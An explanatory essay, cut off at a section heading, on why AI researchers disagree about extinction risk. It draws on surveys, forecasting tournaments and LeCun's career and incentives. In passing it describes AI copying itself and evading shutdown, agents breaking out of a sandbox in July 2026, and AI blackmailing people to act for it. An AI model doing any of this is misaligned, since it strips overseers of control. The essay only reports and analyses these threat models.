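Survey percentages don't reveal people's reasons. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers, presenting arguments that AI poses an existential risk and asking what they thought. Gates chose 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine learning conferences. The emails inviting them asked about AI's benefits and risks and didn't mention AI safety. Few people replied, which Gates said had biased the sample toward "friendly" people.

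Severin Field, who later worked with Douglas and Krueger, used a language model to extract the main objections from 42 of these interviews, then turned the most common ones into survey statements. Several are close to what Ng has said in public. One is that human-level AI is too far away to worry about, which was the point of his remark about Mars. Another is that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, which resembles his argument that governments can order a company to shut down its servers. A third is that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own.

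The main argument of LeCun, the most famous skeptic, is that engineers can give AI safe goals. That argument isn't on the list, so his views may not be typical of skeptical researchers.

### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey emailed to 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. It received 111 responses. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers, most of whom came from a fellowship program that Field belonged to. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

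The last two columns give average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 |
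| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 |

Field found the answers fell into two clusters. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that it won't have its own goals, that the off switch will work and that the risks are overstated, and they want AGI sooner. People who see it as an uncontrollable agent expect it to develop a drive to preserve itself, think of it as more like a species than software, and want developers to be cautious.

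These are tendencies, not two separate camps. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, where 1 would mean they always went together, so many people must hold a mixture. Since 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought those risks were overstated, at least a fifth apparently agreed with both. The two views are consistent, and people who hold both would be hard to assign to either side of the public debate.

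Ng fits the tool cluster fairly well, but LeCun fits neither cluster. He agrees with the tool cluster that people will control AI, and with the other that AI will be an agent. There would be no point in telling him that future AI will have goals, since he already believes it, but the idea might be new to some of the 37% who expect AI to be only a tool.

### Do the skeptics just not know the arguments?

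Field suspects that much skepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature, and many respondents didn't know its vocabulary. A third had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard the name. The same was true of 58% for scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) and 63% for instrumental convergence (70% among academics). Of all respondents, 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. Field's abstract overstates the unfamiliarity by giving 21% as the share who had heard of it at all.

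People who knew the terms were also more worried. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others, but that 15% is roughly four of about 26 people. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for around 5% of the variation in people's answers.

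Even this weak link might not mean that knowledge causes worry. People who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. Safety researchers know the terms because of their jobs, and they may have made up as many as ten of the roughly 23 people who knew instrumental convergence well. People can also know an idea without knowing its name. Just over half the respondents expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation, so some must have accepted much of the idea behind instrumental convergence while hardly knowing the term.

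Field's survey included an experiment that avoids some of these problems. It randomly assigned each person one of four short texts: a piece by Stuart Russell on alignment, two other warnings about technology, and a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Afterward people were slightly more worried, but the differences were too small to rule out chance. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text, so the experiment could detect only a large effect. Reading a text for less than five minutes is also a weak test of what someone would think after studying the subject.

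The AI Impacts results give little support to the theory that skepticism comes mainly from ignorance. Researchers who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher estimates of the risk than those who hadn't, but if the theory were right, they should have been much more worried. The people Gates interviewed had also just heard the arguments when they raised their objections, though they may not have known them well after one hearing.

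Unfamiliarity with instrumental convergence may partly explain why some researchers are skeptical, but it can't explain the skepticism of Melanie Mitchell, who has written about the idea, or LeCun, who has debated it since 2019.

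## Forecasting experiments that brought skeptics and worried experts together

Participants in Field's reading experiment spent only a few minutes with one text. In two other studies, the Forecasting Research Institute, which researches how well people predict events, offered money to people who disagreed about AI risk to argue with each other for weeks or months, and recorded their estimates along the way. Neither study had a comparison group that did no arguing, so they aren't controlled experiments, but they come closer to one than anything else in this dispute.

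### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events a year or two ahead. The rest were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then argued in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then argued in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. Cash prizes rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

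After four months of discussion, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the discussion barely moved either group toward the other.

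Karger and colleagues find this puzzling if the participants were carefully weighing evidence, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already believed and events were unlikely to prove them wrong soon. They point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. Misjudging other people's views does suggest a bias. The extreme long-run forecasts are weaker evidence of one, because someone who expects the danger to arrive only with superintelligence would also make extreme forecasts only for the long run.

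Critics had a simpler explanation. In *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suspected that many participants hadn't heard the arguments about AI extinction before the tournament and had too little time to absorb them among a dozen other questions. Another critic, who had taken part, said he hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, although the organizers had recruited some well-published AI researchers.

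### Eight weeks of looking for cruxes

The institute ran a smaller study in April and May 2023, partly to test these complaints. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reported the results in March 2024. The researchers chose skeptics who had put the chance of extinction below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasoning well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, helped find the worried participants.

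| | Skeptical group | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 11: nine superforecasters and two experts | 11: AI safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median estimate at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median estimate at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The estimates are for an existential catastrophe by 2100, which the study defined narrowly as human extinction or a collapse that leaves fewer than a million people or a tiny economy for at least a million years. A world where billions of people survive under the permanent control of AI wouldn't count. One worried participant went from 65% to 55% because they had come to think this sort of takeover was more likely.

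The skeptics read essays arguing for concern, and most attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists, including one from DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two had to summarize each other's views. The organizers moderated about 35 of these calls.

In the worried group, six people lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs. But three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4 came out. The Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction the day before the study ended. The study had no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much of the drop from 25% to 20% would have happened anyway.

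Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who had mistyped the first answer. The arguments had some effect. One skeptic went from 0.4% to 1.1% after thinking about the dangerous period when AI systems are gaining control but aren't yet clearly superior. Another raised their estimate after discussing instrumental convergence, then lowered it because new regulations seemed likely to slow the technology.

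Misunderstanding doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle to agreement. In a final survey, each group listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched what the other group had written for itself. The skeptics mentioned instrumental convergence and the difficulty of alignment. Among the skeptical arguments the worried group listed were the difficulty of killing everyone and how little of the case for risk rests on real examples. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that deeper understanding may require more than being able to summarize an argument, and some participants complained that the other side had missed their point.

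### How to score a crux

The participants and organizers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and made forecasts on the most promising. Nearly all were events that would or wouldn't happen by 2030, whereas the cruxes Byrnes proposed for LeCun and Mitchell were claims to argue about. An event is a good crux if its outcome is very uncertain and knowing it would change your estimate of the risk.

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. She also thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown.

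| | Alice's probability | Her new estimate of catastrophe | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| It happens | 35% | 28% | +8 |
| It doesn't happen | 65% | 15.7% | −4.3 |

Her estimate will move up or down by an average of 0.35 × 8 + 0.65 × 4.3, or about 5.6 points. The expected rises and falls have to cancel out, because if she expected to end up more worried, she should be more worried already.

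The study measures these moves on a logarithmic scale, since going from 0.1% to 0.2% is often a bigger change of mind than going from 15% to 18%. When an estimate moves from q to p, the size of the move is

D = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

With logarithms to base 10, D is 0.00797 if the event happens and 0.00266 if it doesn't. Weighting these by their probabilities gives 0.0045, the "value of information". Learning for certain whether the catastrophe was coming would score 0.217 for Alice, so learning whether this event happens is about 2% as informative to her. That is a fairly good score by the study's standards.

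The method makes it hard for any event to score well with a confident skeptic. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't, without contradiction, see more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk is already a 0.1% risk. The median skeptic said that two escalating AI disasters by 2030, the larger killing at least 100,000 people or doing $10 billion of damage, would raise their estimate thirteenfold, to 1.3%. The event still scored poorly because the median skeptic gave it only a 0.25% chance.

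### The best crux and a proof that hardly mattered

The researchers paired every skeptic with every worried participant, making 121 pairs, and calculated how much the answer to each question would be expected to narrow each pair's disagreement. For 49 of the pairs, the question expected to narrow it most was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI can plan its own replication, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory.

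The typical pair on this question were two people with the aliases Blake and Yael:

| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (worried) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate at the time | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If testers find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake put the chance of a positive finding at 15% and Yael put it at 31.5%, which the study combines into about 22%. The expected gap is then 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or a little under 22 points, about one point less than before. On the study's logarithmic scale, the best crux closes about 5% of the disagreement.

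It does even that mainly by reassuring Yael if the abilities don't appear, but if they do, she and Blake will be further apart than they are now. Other skeptics would react more strongly than Blake, and the median skeptic's risk estimate would rise tenfold to 1%, but the median skeptic gave such a finding only a 1% chance. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026, which is relevant to this question but doesn't settle it, because breaking out isn't the same as replicating and evading shutdown in the outside world.

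Another of the 2023 questions was whether AI would, by 2030, be responsible for solving one of a short list of famous mathematical problems. The list included the Riemann hypothesis, so its proof has probably settled the question. The median skeptic had put the chance at 20% and the median worried participant at 10%. Both groups expected the result to barely change their estimates of catastrophe. The skeptics' median estimate would be 0.12% if AI solved one of the problems and 0.10% if it didn't, and the worried group's would be slightly lower if it did. LeCun and Marcus kept their views on extinction after the Riemann proof, as both groups in the study had expected to do themselves.

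For each group, the most informative question that would be resolved by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median worried participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered that question wouldn't change their estimates at all. The skeptics cared much more about whether superforecasters became worried. Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that participants simply planned to copy their peers. More likely, each group assumed that people it trusted would change their minds only if something important had happened.

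These scores are rough because each group had only 11 people, so chance could easily reorder most of the list. Nobody asked how participants would react if several of the events happened together. People may also be bad at predicting their own reactions. The worried group's median estimate if the two escalating disasters happened was 37% after about ten minutes' thought, but 17% after about an hour on nearly the same question, perhaps because some now expected the disasters to frighten governments into acting. Worried participants also often said that particular new policies wouldn't change their estimates much, yet three of them lowered their estimates during the study because of the political response to AI.

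### The same danger in different centuries

The two groups made similar forecasts about how capable AI will become. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI will outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work, and the median worried participant gave 88%. They disagreed much more about when AI will displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group gave a median date of 2045, and the skeptics gave 2450.

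The researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, which included extinction, the loss of half the world's population and a collapse in human well-being:

| Median chance of at least one bad outcome | Skeptical group | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 30% | 40% |

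The medians come from separate answers, so the columns don't add up exactly. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) singled out the skeptics' 30% as one of the study's most thought-provoking results. The skeptics' answer resembles Ng's remark about Mars in placing a real danger too far off to be pressing. But nobody has shown that people can forecast a century ahead, let alone a thousand years, and the answer covers outcomes much milder than extinction. The median forecast for AI deliberately wiping out humanity by 2100 was 0.02% among the skeptics and 12% among the worried experts.

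The skeptics expected such a long delay partly because self-driving cars had shown how many awkward tasks remain after a machine has learned the ordinary ones. They also thought physical skills would lag behind mental ones, which is close to LeCun's view, and that an AI would need physical skills to take power. They gave a 20% chance that people would build powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with the worried group's 4%. The worried group replied that an AI could work through computers or pay and blackmail people to act for it, and that human-level AI would quickly speed up AI research.

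### What has to go right, and what has to go wrong

Rosenberg and colleagues attribute much of the remaining disagreement to differences in worldview. A worried participant with the alias Teshi described one such difference. Skeptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, as Ng did for the Senate forum, while worried people list the things that must go right for humanity to survive and multiply those probabilities.

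If extinction requires five independent failures, each with a 50% chance, the risk is about 3%. If survival instead requires five independent successes, each with an 80% chance, humanity has only about a 33% chance of surviving, even though each step is more likely to go well. Both calculations are correct, and which one applies depends on whether humanity would survive if nobody did anything special.

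The skeptics started from how slowly the world usually changes and how often elaborate predictions fail, while the worried group started from the large animals that died out after humans arrived. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was the claim that humanity would die out after hundreds of thousands of years, and the worried group thought it was the claim that humanity would survive alongside something more intelligent.

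These worldviews describe the disagreement well but don't really explain it. The researchers inferred them from what people wrote during the study, so they can't show that the worldviews produced the estimates. They say they don't know why some people trust long theoretical arguments and others trust historical comparisons, and mention training, personality and social incentives as possible reasons. *Risk Analysis* published the study in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

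### Who was right about AI in the short run

Superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall on the 38 tournament questions that had answers by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. If one camp had clearly understood AI better, its short-term forecasts should have been more accurate.

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models did better than expected on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The superforecasters predicted that an AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students, in 2035, and the experts predicted 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal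 standard in July 2025.

This counts somewhat against the skeptics, because one of their main reasons for not worrying was that technology changes slowly. It doesn't show that the worried group's estimates of extinction risk were right. A forecaster can underestimate how fast AI test scores will rise and still be right that AI won't have the goal of killing people, and the skeptics in the 2023 study already expected very capable AI this century. They also gave a higher probability than the worried group did to AI solving a famous mathematical problem.

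### How far the results apply to LeCun and Ng

Most participants in both studies were not leading machine learning researchers. In the 2023 study, nine of the eleven skeptics were generalist forecasters, one of whom admitted to "operating completely outside of my area of expertise" when asked about the price of computing power. Generalists have to decide which experts to trust, while LeCun can judge a technical argument for himself. A good argument might therefore persuade him when it wouldn't persuade a forecaster, or he might reject a bad one sooner.

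Some of the forecasters nonetheless gave the same reasons as prominent skeptics. Ng and Marcus argue that killing everyone is hard, Melanie Mitchell complains that the evidence is theoretical, and LeCun expects guardrails to work. But the skeptical forecasters were far less dismissive than LeCun. Several said that even their low estimates were worryingly high, and one called a 1% risk "a high risk".

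The finding most likely to apply to prominent researchers is that people can state the case for concern fairly, spend 80 hours on it and still reject it. The conditions were unusually good for changing one's mind. Participants were paid for their time and had moderators to calm the arguments. They also appeared in the results under aliases, so nobody had to back down in public, whereas LeCun and Ng argue under their own names about their life's work.

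Small changes of belief are also fairly common when opponents in other fields work together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had done so described some change of belief, 24% described none and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars had often run new studies together, whereas the people arguing about AI in 2023 mostly had only each other's reasoning to consider. The skeptics had said they wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated in the real world.

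## Why the objections persisted: explanations compared

Unfamiliarity with the arguments can't explain why LeCun, Ng and the skeptical forecasters still reject them. That leaves at least seven explanations, which lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| The skeptics have the better argument | Well-informed neutral people move toward them |
| They have a reasonable objection that nobody has fully answered | The same objection keeps coming back, and the replies miss part of it |
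| They want data or a working design before they worry | Demonstrations move them, and they hold their own claims to the same standard |
| They have a financial or institutional interest | Their views change with their jobs |
| Public commitment and status bind them | They concede more in private or under an alias |
| Hostile exchanges hardened them | Their views harden after the fights, and friendly conversations work better |
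| The two sides started from different probabilities | The same evidence moves both sides without bringing them together |

Several of these explanations could be true of the same person. They also don't show who is right, since LeCun could be both stubborn and correct.

### LeCun changes employers

LeCun, Hinton and Bengio worked on the same technology for decades and shared a prize for it, so their training can't easily explain why they disagree, but their employers might. Fortune (2023) pointed out that Hinton and LeCun went to work for big technology companies and Bengio did not. Hinton, however, left Google before he spoke out. LeCun was still at Meta when he told TIME in 2023 that working there "colors my opinion, to some extent".

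LeCun's departure from Meta in late 2025 was a rough test of how much. That June, Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data-labeling company Scale AI and put its 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new superintelligence division. Fortune (2025) reported that LeCun then had to report to Wang, while Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, pushed to release products based on language models quickly. LeCun had been saying in public that such models would never reason or plan as well as people.

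Yann LeCun announced that he would leave Meta after twelve years and that Meta would remain a partner of his new company, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup*. He then told the *Financial Times* that some people at Meta would probably like him to stop calling language models a dead end on the way to superintelligence. "I'm not gonna change my mind because some dude thinks I'm wrong," he said, as quoted in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

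The new company, AMI Labs, is building systems around world models. LeCun became its executive chairman and chose Alexandre LeBrun, the founder of a French health-technology company, to run it. In December Fortune (2025) reported that AMI hoped to raise €500 million. By March it had raised about €890 million ($1.03 billion), and investors valued it at $3.5 billion before the new money, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026).

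LeCun kept his view of extinction risk after he left Meta for AMI, which is evidence against the idea that he held it to please Meta. But AMI is also an AI company and could also suffer if frightened governments restricted AI research, so he may still have had a commercial reason to hold that view.

However, AMI gives LeCun a reason to exaggerate the danger of language models. Its launch announcement, AMI Labs' *Official launch* (2026), promises systems that are "controllable and safe". If the public came to fear language models, he could sell his own design as the safe alternative, the kind of marketing Ng suspects other companies of. Yet when OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026, LeCun blamed the sandboxes rather than the models.

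Financial interest explains his forecasts about language models a little better, since a $3.5 billion company now depends on those forecasts being right. But he made them while his employer was investing in the opposite view, so he more likely founded the company because he believed them.

### Money on both sides

Looking at more people makes the financial explanation weaker still:

| | Skeptical | Worried |
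|---|---|---|
| Runs or invests in AI companies | LeCun, Ng | Amodei of Anthropic, Hassabis of Google DeepMind |
| Has a less obvious stake | Jordan, Melanie Mitchell | Bengio, Hinton since he left Google |

Jordan, who works at Inria, France's public research institute for computing, is about as dismissive of the extinction argument as LeCun. He could still earn consulting fees or own shares, but his case shows that a researcher can reject the argument without a technology company as his main employer. This handful of people isn't a random sample, so a survey asking a few hundred researchers about their income and their estimates of the risk would be a much better test.

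Hinton's departure from Google suggests that a job can affect what people say, but it doesn't show that Google had changed what he believed.

Ng and LeCun apply the same explanation to people worried about AI risk, accusing them of seeking money, attention and favorable rules. In October 2026 LeCun told Forlini that people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push". He meant effective altruism, a philosophical movement long concerned with AI risk. He pointed out that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, which funded the 2023 forecasting study.

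This argument has some merit. Someone paid by a foundation that worries about AI has a conflict of interest much like LeCun's at Meta. But Hinton and Bengio were already famous, and warning about their own life's work was an unlikely way to protect their reputations. Forlini also mentions a *Financial Times* report that staff at several leading AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute had sought counseling, taken time off or spoken publicly about their distress because they feared their work could cause serious harm. LeCun calls this sort of fear "paranoia". He may be right that it is excessive, but the fact that some staff sought counseling suggests that it is sincere.

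People can also believe what they want to believe without being paid for it. Bengio suspects that researchers look away from a painful possibility. That would help explain LeCun's confidence better than it would explain Bengio's own worry, which he would like somebody to talk him out of. But a person who warns the world can also enjoy a flattering self-image. Bengio asks people with strong positions on both sides to examine the emotions behind their certainty.

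### What arguing does to the person who argues

LeCun and Ng have defended their views in public for about a decade, and experiments suggest that doing so could by itself make them more confident. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) studied 473 debaters at four international tournaments that randomly assigned them to argue for or against a motion. They had 15 minutes to prepare and couldn't do research. Just before the debaters spoke, the researchers asked them to estimate the probability that factual statements related to the motion were true, and paid them for accuracy.

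Debaters were more likely to believe statements that helped their side, and they became more confident that other teams arguing the same side would win. Both effects were about a quarter of a standard deviation. If beliefs follow a bell curve, this puts the average debater on one side at about the 60th percentile of the other side. The effects were about 21% as large as the average effect in laboratory studies.

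An hour of debate didn't remove the gap, even though the debaters could afterward list more arguments for the other side. Raising the prize for accuracy from 5 to 50 euros didn't clearly reduce it either. More experienced and successful debaters distorted the facts less but were just as overconfident about their side's case.

Because the tournaments assigned the sides at random, the experiment can show that having to argue for a position changes what people believe. It is less clear how far this applies to famous scientists. LeCun chose his side, and years of argument could have a bigger effect than 15 minutes of preparation. But he also knows far more about AI than the debaters knew about their motions. A shift of a quarter of a standard deviation seems much too small to explain the gap between Ng's estimate of one in ten million and Hinton's of 10% to 20%. Hinton and Bengio have also been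 arguing in public since 2023, so the effect should have made them more confident too.

Research on how experts respond to evidence in their own field is more encouraging. One project asked psychologists how large certain effects were, then asked again after several laboratories had tried to reproduce them. The psychologists changed their beliefs in the right direction and predicted well how much they would change them, according to UC Merced's *Smaldino Studies Change in Psychologists’ Beliefs in New Study* (2021). A University of Alabama thesis, *Pscyologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beleifs After Replication Evidence* (2021, spelling as in the original), gives the number of participants as 1,096. They changed their beliefs less than they should have according to a statistical model that assumed they trusted the results, but the researchers found no evidence that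 personal investment in an effect made people change their beliefs less.

Another project gave research teams the same data on whether religious people report greater well-being. *Subjective evidence evaluation survey for many-analysts studies* reports that after analyzing the data, 45% of the teams found the idea more plausible, 10% found it less plausible and 45% had not changed their view. The share that considered it likely rose from 74% to 95%. Some teams probably couldn't raise their rating, because the scale had only four points and they had started near the top.

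In both projects, researchers got direct evidence on the question they had been asked. No one can test the arrival of superintelligence through repeated experiments in different laboratories. The studies suggest that experts are a bit too stubborn but will usually follow good data, and they have had very little good data on AI takeover.

### Status and insults

Bengio's public reversal in 2023 counts against the idea that researchers can't abandon a position once they have taken it publicly, though he has written that it is difficult to accept having been wrong "in the eyes of others".

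LeCun, too, admits mistakes and surprises when less is at stake. He had long argued for self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting parts of its data, and hoped it would teach machines about the world through video. He told readers of his piece with Manyika that he hadn't expected it to succeed mainly with text. He also doesn't claim authority on AI's effect on jobs. He advised people not to listen to Amodei, Altman, Bengio, Hinton "or me on this topic", as Capacity, a technology news site, reported in 2026.

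TIME suggested another way status might matter. Other scientists mocked LeCun's ideas about neural networks for decades before he turned out to be right, and the magazine asked him whether this had strengthened his current convictions. He said only that he had always been opinionated. Someone with that history might naturally discount majority opinion, but Hinton and Bengio have much the same history.

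The skeptics in the 2023 forecasting study appeared under aliases, so they should have changed their estimates more than they did if fear of losing face were the main obstacle. But most of them weren't prominent researchers and had less reputation to protect. A fair test would compare anonymous estimates from people like LeCun and Ng with their public statements, and nobody has published such estimates.

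The effect of hostility is just as hard to isolate. LeCun has become ruder. In 2019 he felt that Russell had called him stupid, but he still listed things they could agree on. In 2026 he called effective altruism "super toxic" and Amodei "crazy". But he had rejected the takeover argument before the worst of the fights, so the insults can't have caused his conclusion. Friendly treatment didn't change minds either, in Ng's cordial conversation with Hinton or in the forecasters' calls, which moderators kept calm.

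Schwardmann and colleagues cite laboratory and Twitter experiments in which exposure to opposing views hardened people's own, and another experiment in which reading news from the other side made people less hostile to it. Given these results on ordinary political topics, hostility may have made LeCun less willing to listen, and his own insults may have done the same to his critics. The public exchanges don't show what LeCun would have concluded if everyone had been polite.

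### The same evidence, different starting points

Two people can disagree for a long time without either of them being biased. Suppose a skeptic thinks there is a 0.1% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, and a worried researcher thinks there is a 10% chance. They then see a piece of evidence, and agree that it is five times as likely to appear if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, tells both of them to multiply their odds by five:

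new odds = old odds × 5

| | Skeptic | Worried researcher |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 to 999, or 0.1% | 1 to 9, or 10% |
| After one such piece of evidence | 5 to 999, or 0.5% | 5 to 9, or 36% |
| After two | 25 to 999, or 2.4% | 25 to 9, or 74% |
| After five | 3,125 to 999, or 76% | 3,125 to 9, or 99.7% |

After the first piece of evidence, the gap between them grows from about 10 percentage points to about 35. The worried researcher may think the skeptic ignored the evidence, although both gave it the same weight.

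Enough independent evidence would bring them into agreement. Five reports of agents escaping from badly built sandboxes are much weaker evidence than five separate discoveries. The amount needed also depends on how low the skeptic's initial estimate is. LeCun once compared the risk to that of an asteroid wiping us out, which Tegmark put at 1 in 100 million. Someone who really started at that estimate would need twelve independent pieces of evidence this strong to get past 50%.

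People can also disagree about how much a piece of evidence should change their minds. In the 2023 forecasting study, Blake and Yael both said how they would react if testers found that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Judging by their answers, the finding would multiply Blake's odds of catastrophe by about 1.1 and Yael's by about 1.5. LeCun appears to have left his odds unchanged after the July 2026 incident, because he thinks bad sandboxes leak whether or not AI can be controlled.

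This fits the split between LeCun and Hinton well. LeCun told TIME that Hinton thinks language models are smarter than LeCun does, and that Hinton therefore "realized, all of a sudden," that superintelligence was something to worry about. Hinton already believed that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones, so he was alarmed to think that very intelligent machines might come soon. LeCun sees no connection between being intelligent and wanting to take over, so the same prospect gave him much less reason to worry.

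In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) found a similar pattern among a larger group. They used several language models to break down what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast had said about AI into separate premises, then compared thousands of pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk to find the disagreements that didn't depend on any others. On average, 40% of these disagreements were about cause and effect, 26% about forecasts, 19% about present facts and 11% about values.

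LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects everyone to have an AI assistant that blocks manipulative AI systems much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy replies, in effect, that people could not improve these defenses after a failure that caused extinction.

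The analysis is good evidence against the idea that skeptics simply care less about humanity. It is weaker evidence against the idea that they have hidden motives, as Koçak and colleagues accept, because the reasons people give on a podcast may not be the ones that convinced them. Someone whose real motive was to protect his company would probably also talk about cause and effect.

### Waiting for evidence, or for an answer

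Of the skeptics, Ng comes closest to simply waiting for evidence. He had asked for something concrete, and he responded to the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos. His response didn't extend to extinction risk, but a model that can find software flaws is a long way from one that can kill everyone.

LeCun is less consistent. He told Manyika that scientists need to publish their work because "you can fool yourself", and that the scientific method exists to prevent this. He has published his plan for safe AI, but nobody has tested whether its guardrails would hold in a superhuman machine. He treats that plan as a reason not to worry while calling other people's studies "dubious". If he were only waiting for data, he should also be unsure about his own design.

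The worried side also has a double standard, since Bengio demands much stronger evidence for dismissing the danger than for worrying about it. This standard makes sense for deciding on precautions, but skeptics can reasonably object when people treat it as evidence that catastrophe is more likely.

The skeptics may also have kept their view because their arguments are better. Russell's example of the coffee robot refuted LeCun's argument from evolution, but LeCun's critics haven't shown that a dangerous machine would beat all other machines, or that people would fail to notice the danger in time.

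LeCun has claimed several times that people won't deploy AI they can't make safe. Bengio answered with the atomic bomb and fossil fuels, which are good examples of people going ahead despite a danger. But we can't infer from them what companies and governments would do after a clear warning that an AI system was about to escape their control, and another argument about the robot's off switch won't settle that question.

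### How the explanations rank

The first three explanations below have the most support, and they don't require anybody to be dishonest. There is too little public evidence to test the last three properly.

| | Explanation | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Different starting probabilities, and different views of what the evidence is worth | Strong: it fits the three prizewinners and the forecasters |
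| 2 | A reasonable objection with only a partial answer | Fairly strong, especially on whether people would stop in time |
| 3 | A demand for data or a working design | Fairly strong for Ng, weak for LeCun |
| 4 | Financial or institutional interest | Weak as the main cause: people with and without a stake reach both conclusions |
| 5 | Public commitment and status | Plausible from experiments, but untested on prominent researchers |
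| 6 | Hostile exchanges | Plausible for LeCun's tone, untested for his conclusion |
| Not ranked | The skeptics have the better argument overall | Untested: it depends on machines that nobody has built |

The top explanation is incomplete because it leaves out where the starting probabilities came from. LeCun and Hinton had opposite intuitions about intelligence and control long before ChatGPT, and their shared training doesn't explain that difference. An interviewer could ask each of them which examples first persuaded him, and whether those examples would still persuade him if he were hearing them for the first time.

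## Whether to address prominent skeptics or the researchers who follow them

People who want AI researchers to take extinction risk seriously have limited time, and LeCun and Ng have already heard the case from colleagues they respect. Arguing with them may still be worthwhile because they are so influential, but the same time may do more good if spent on students, junior researchers and others who haven't made up their minds.

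### Reasons to keep answering LeCun and Ng

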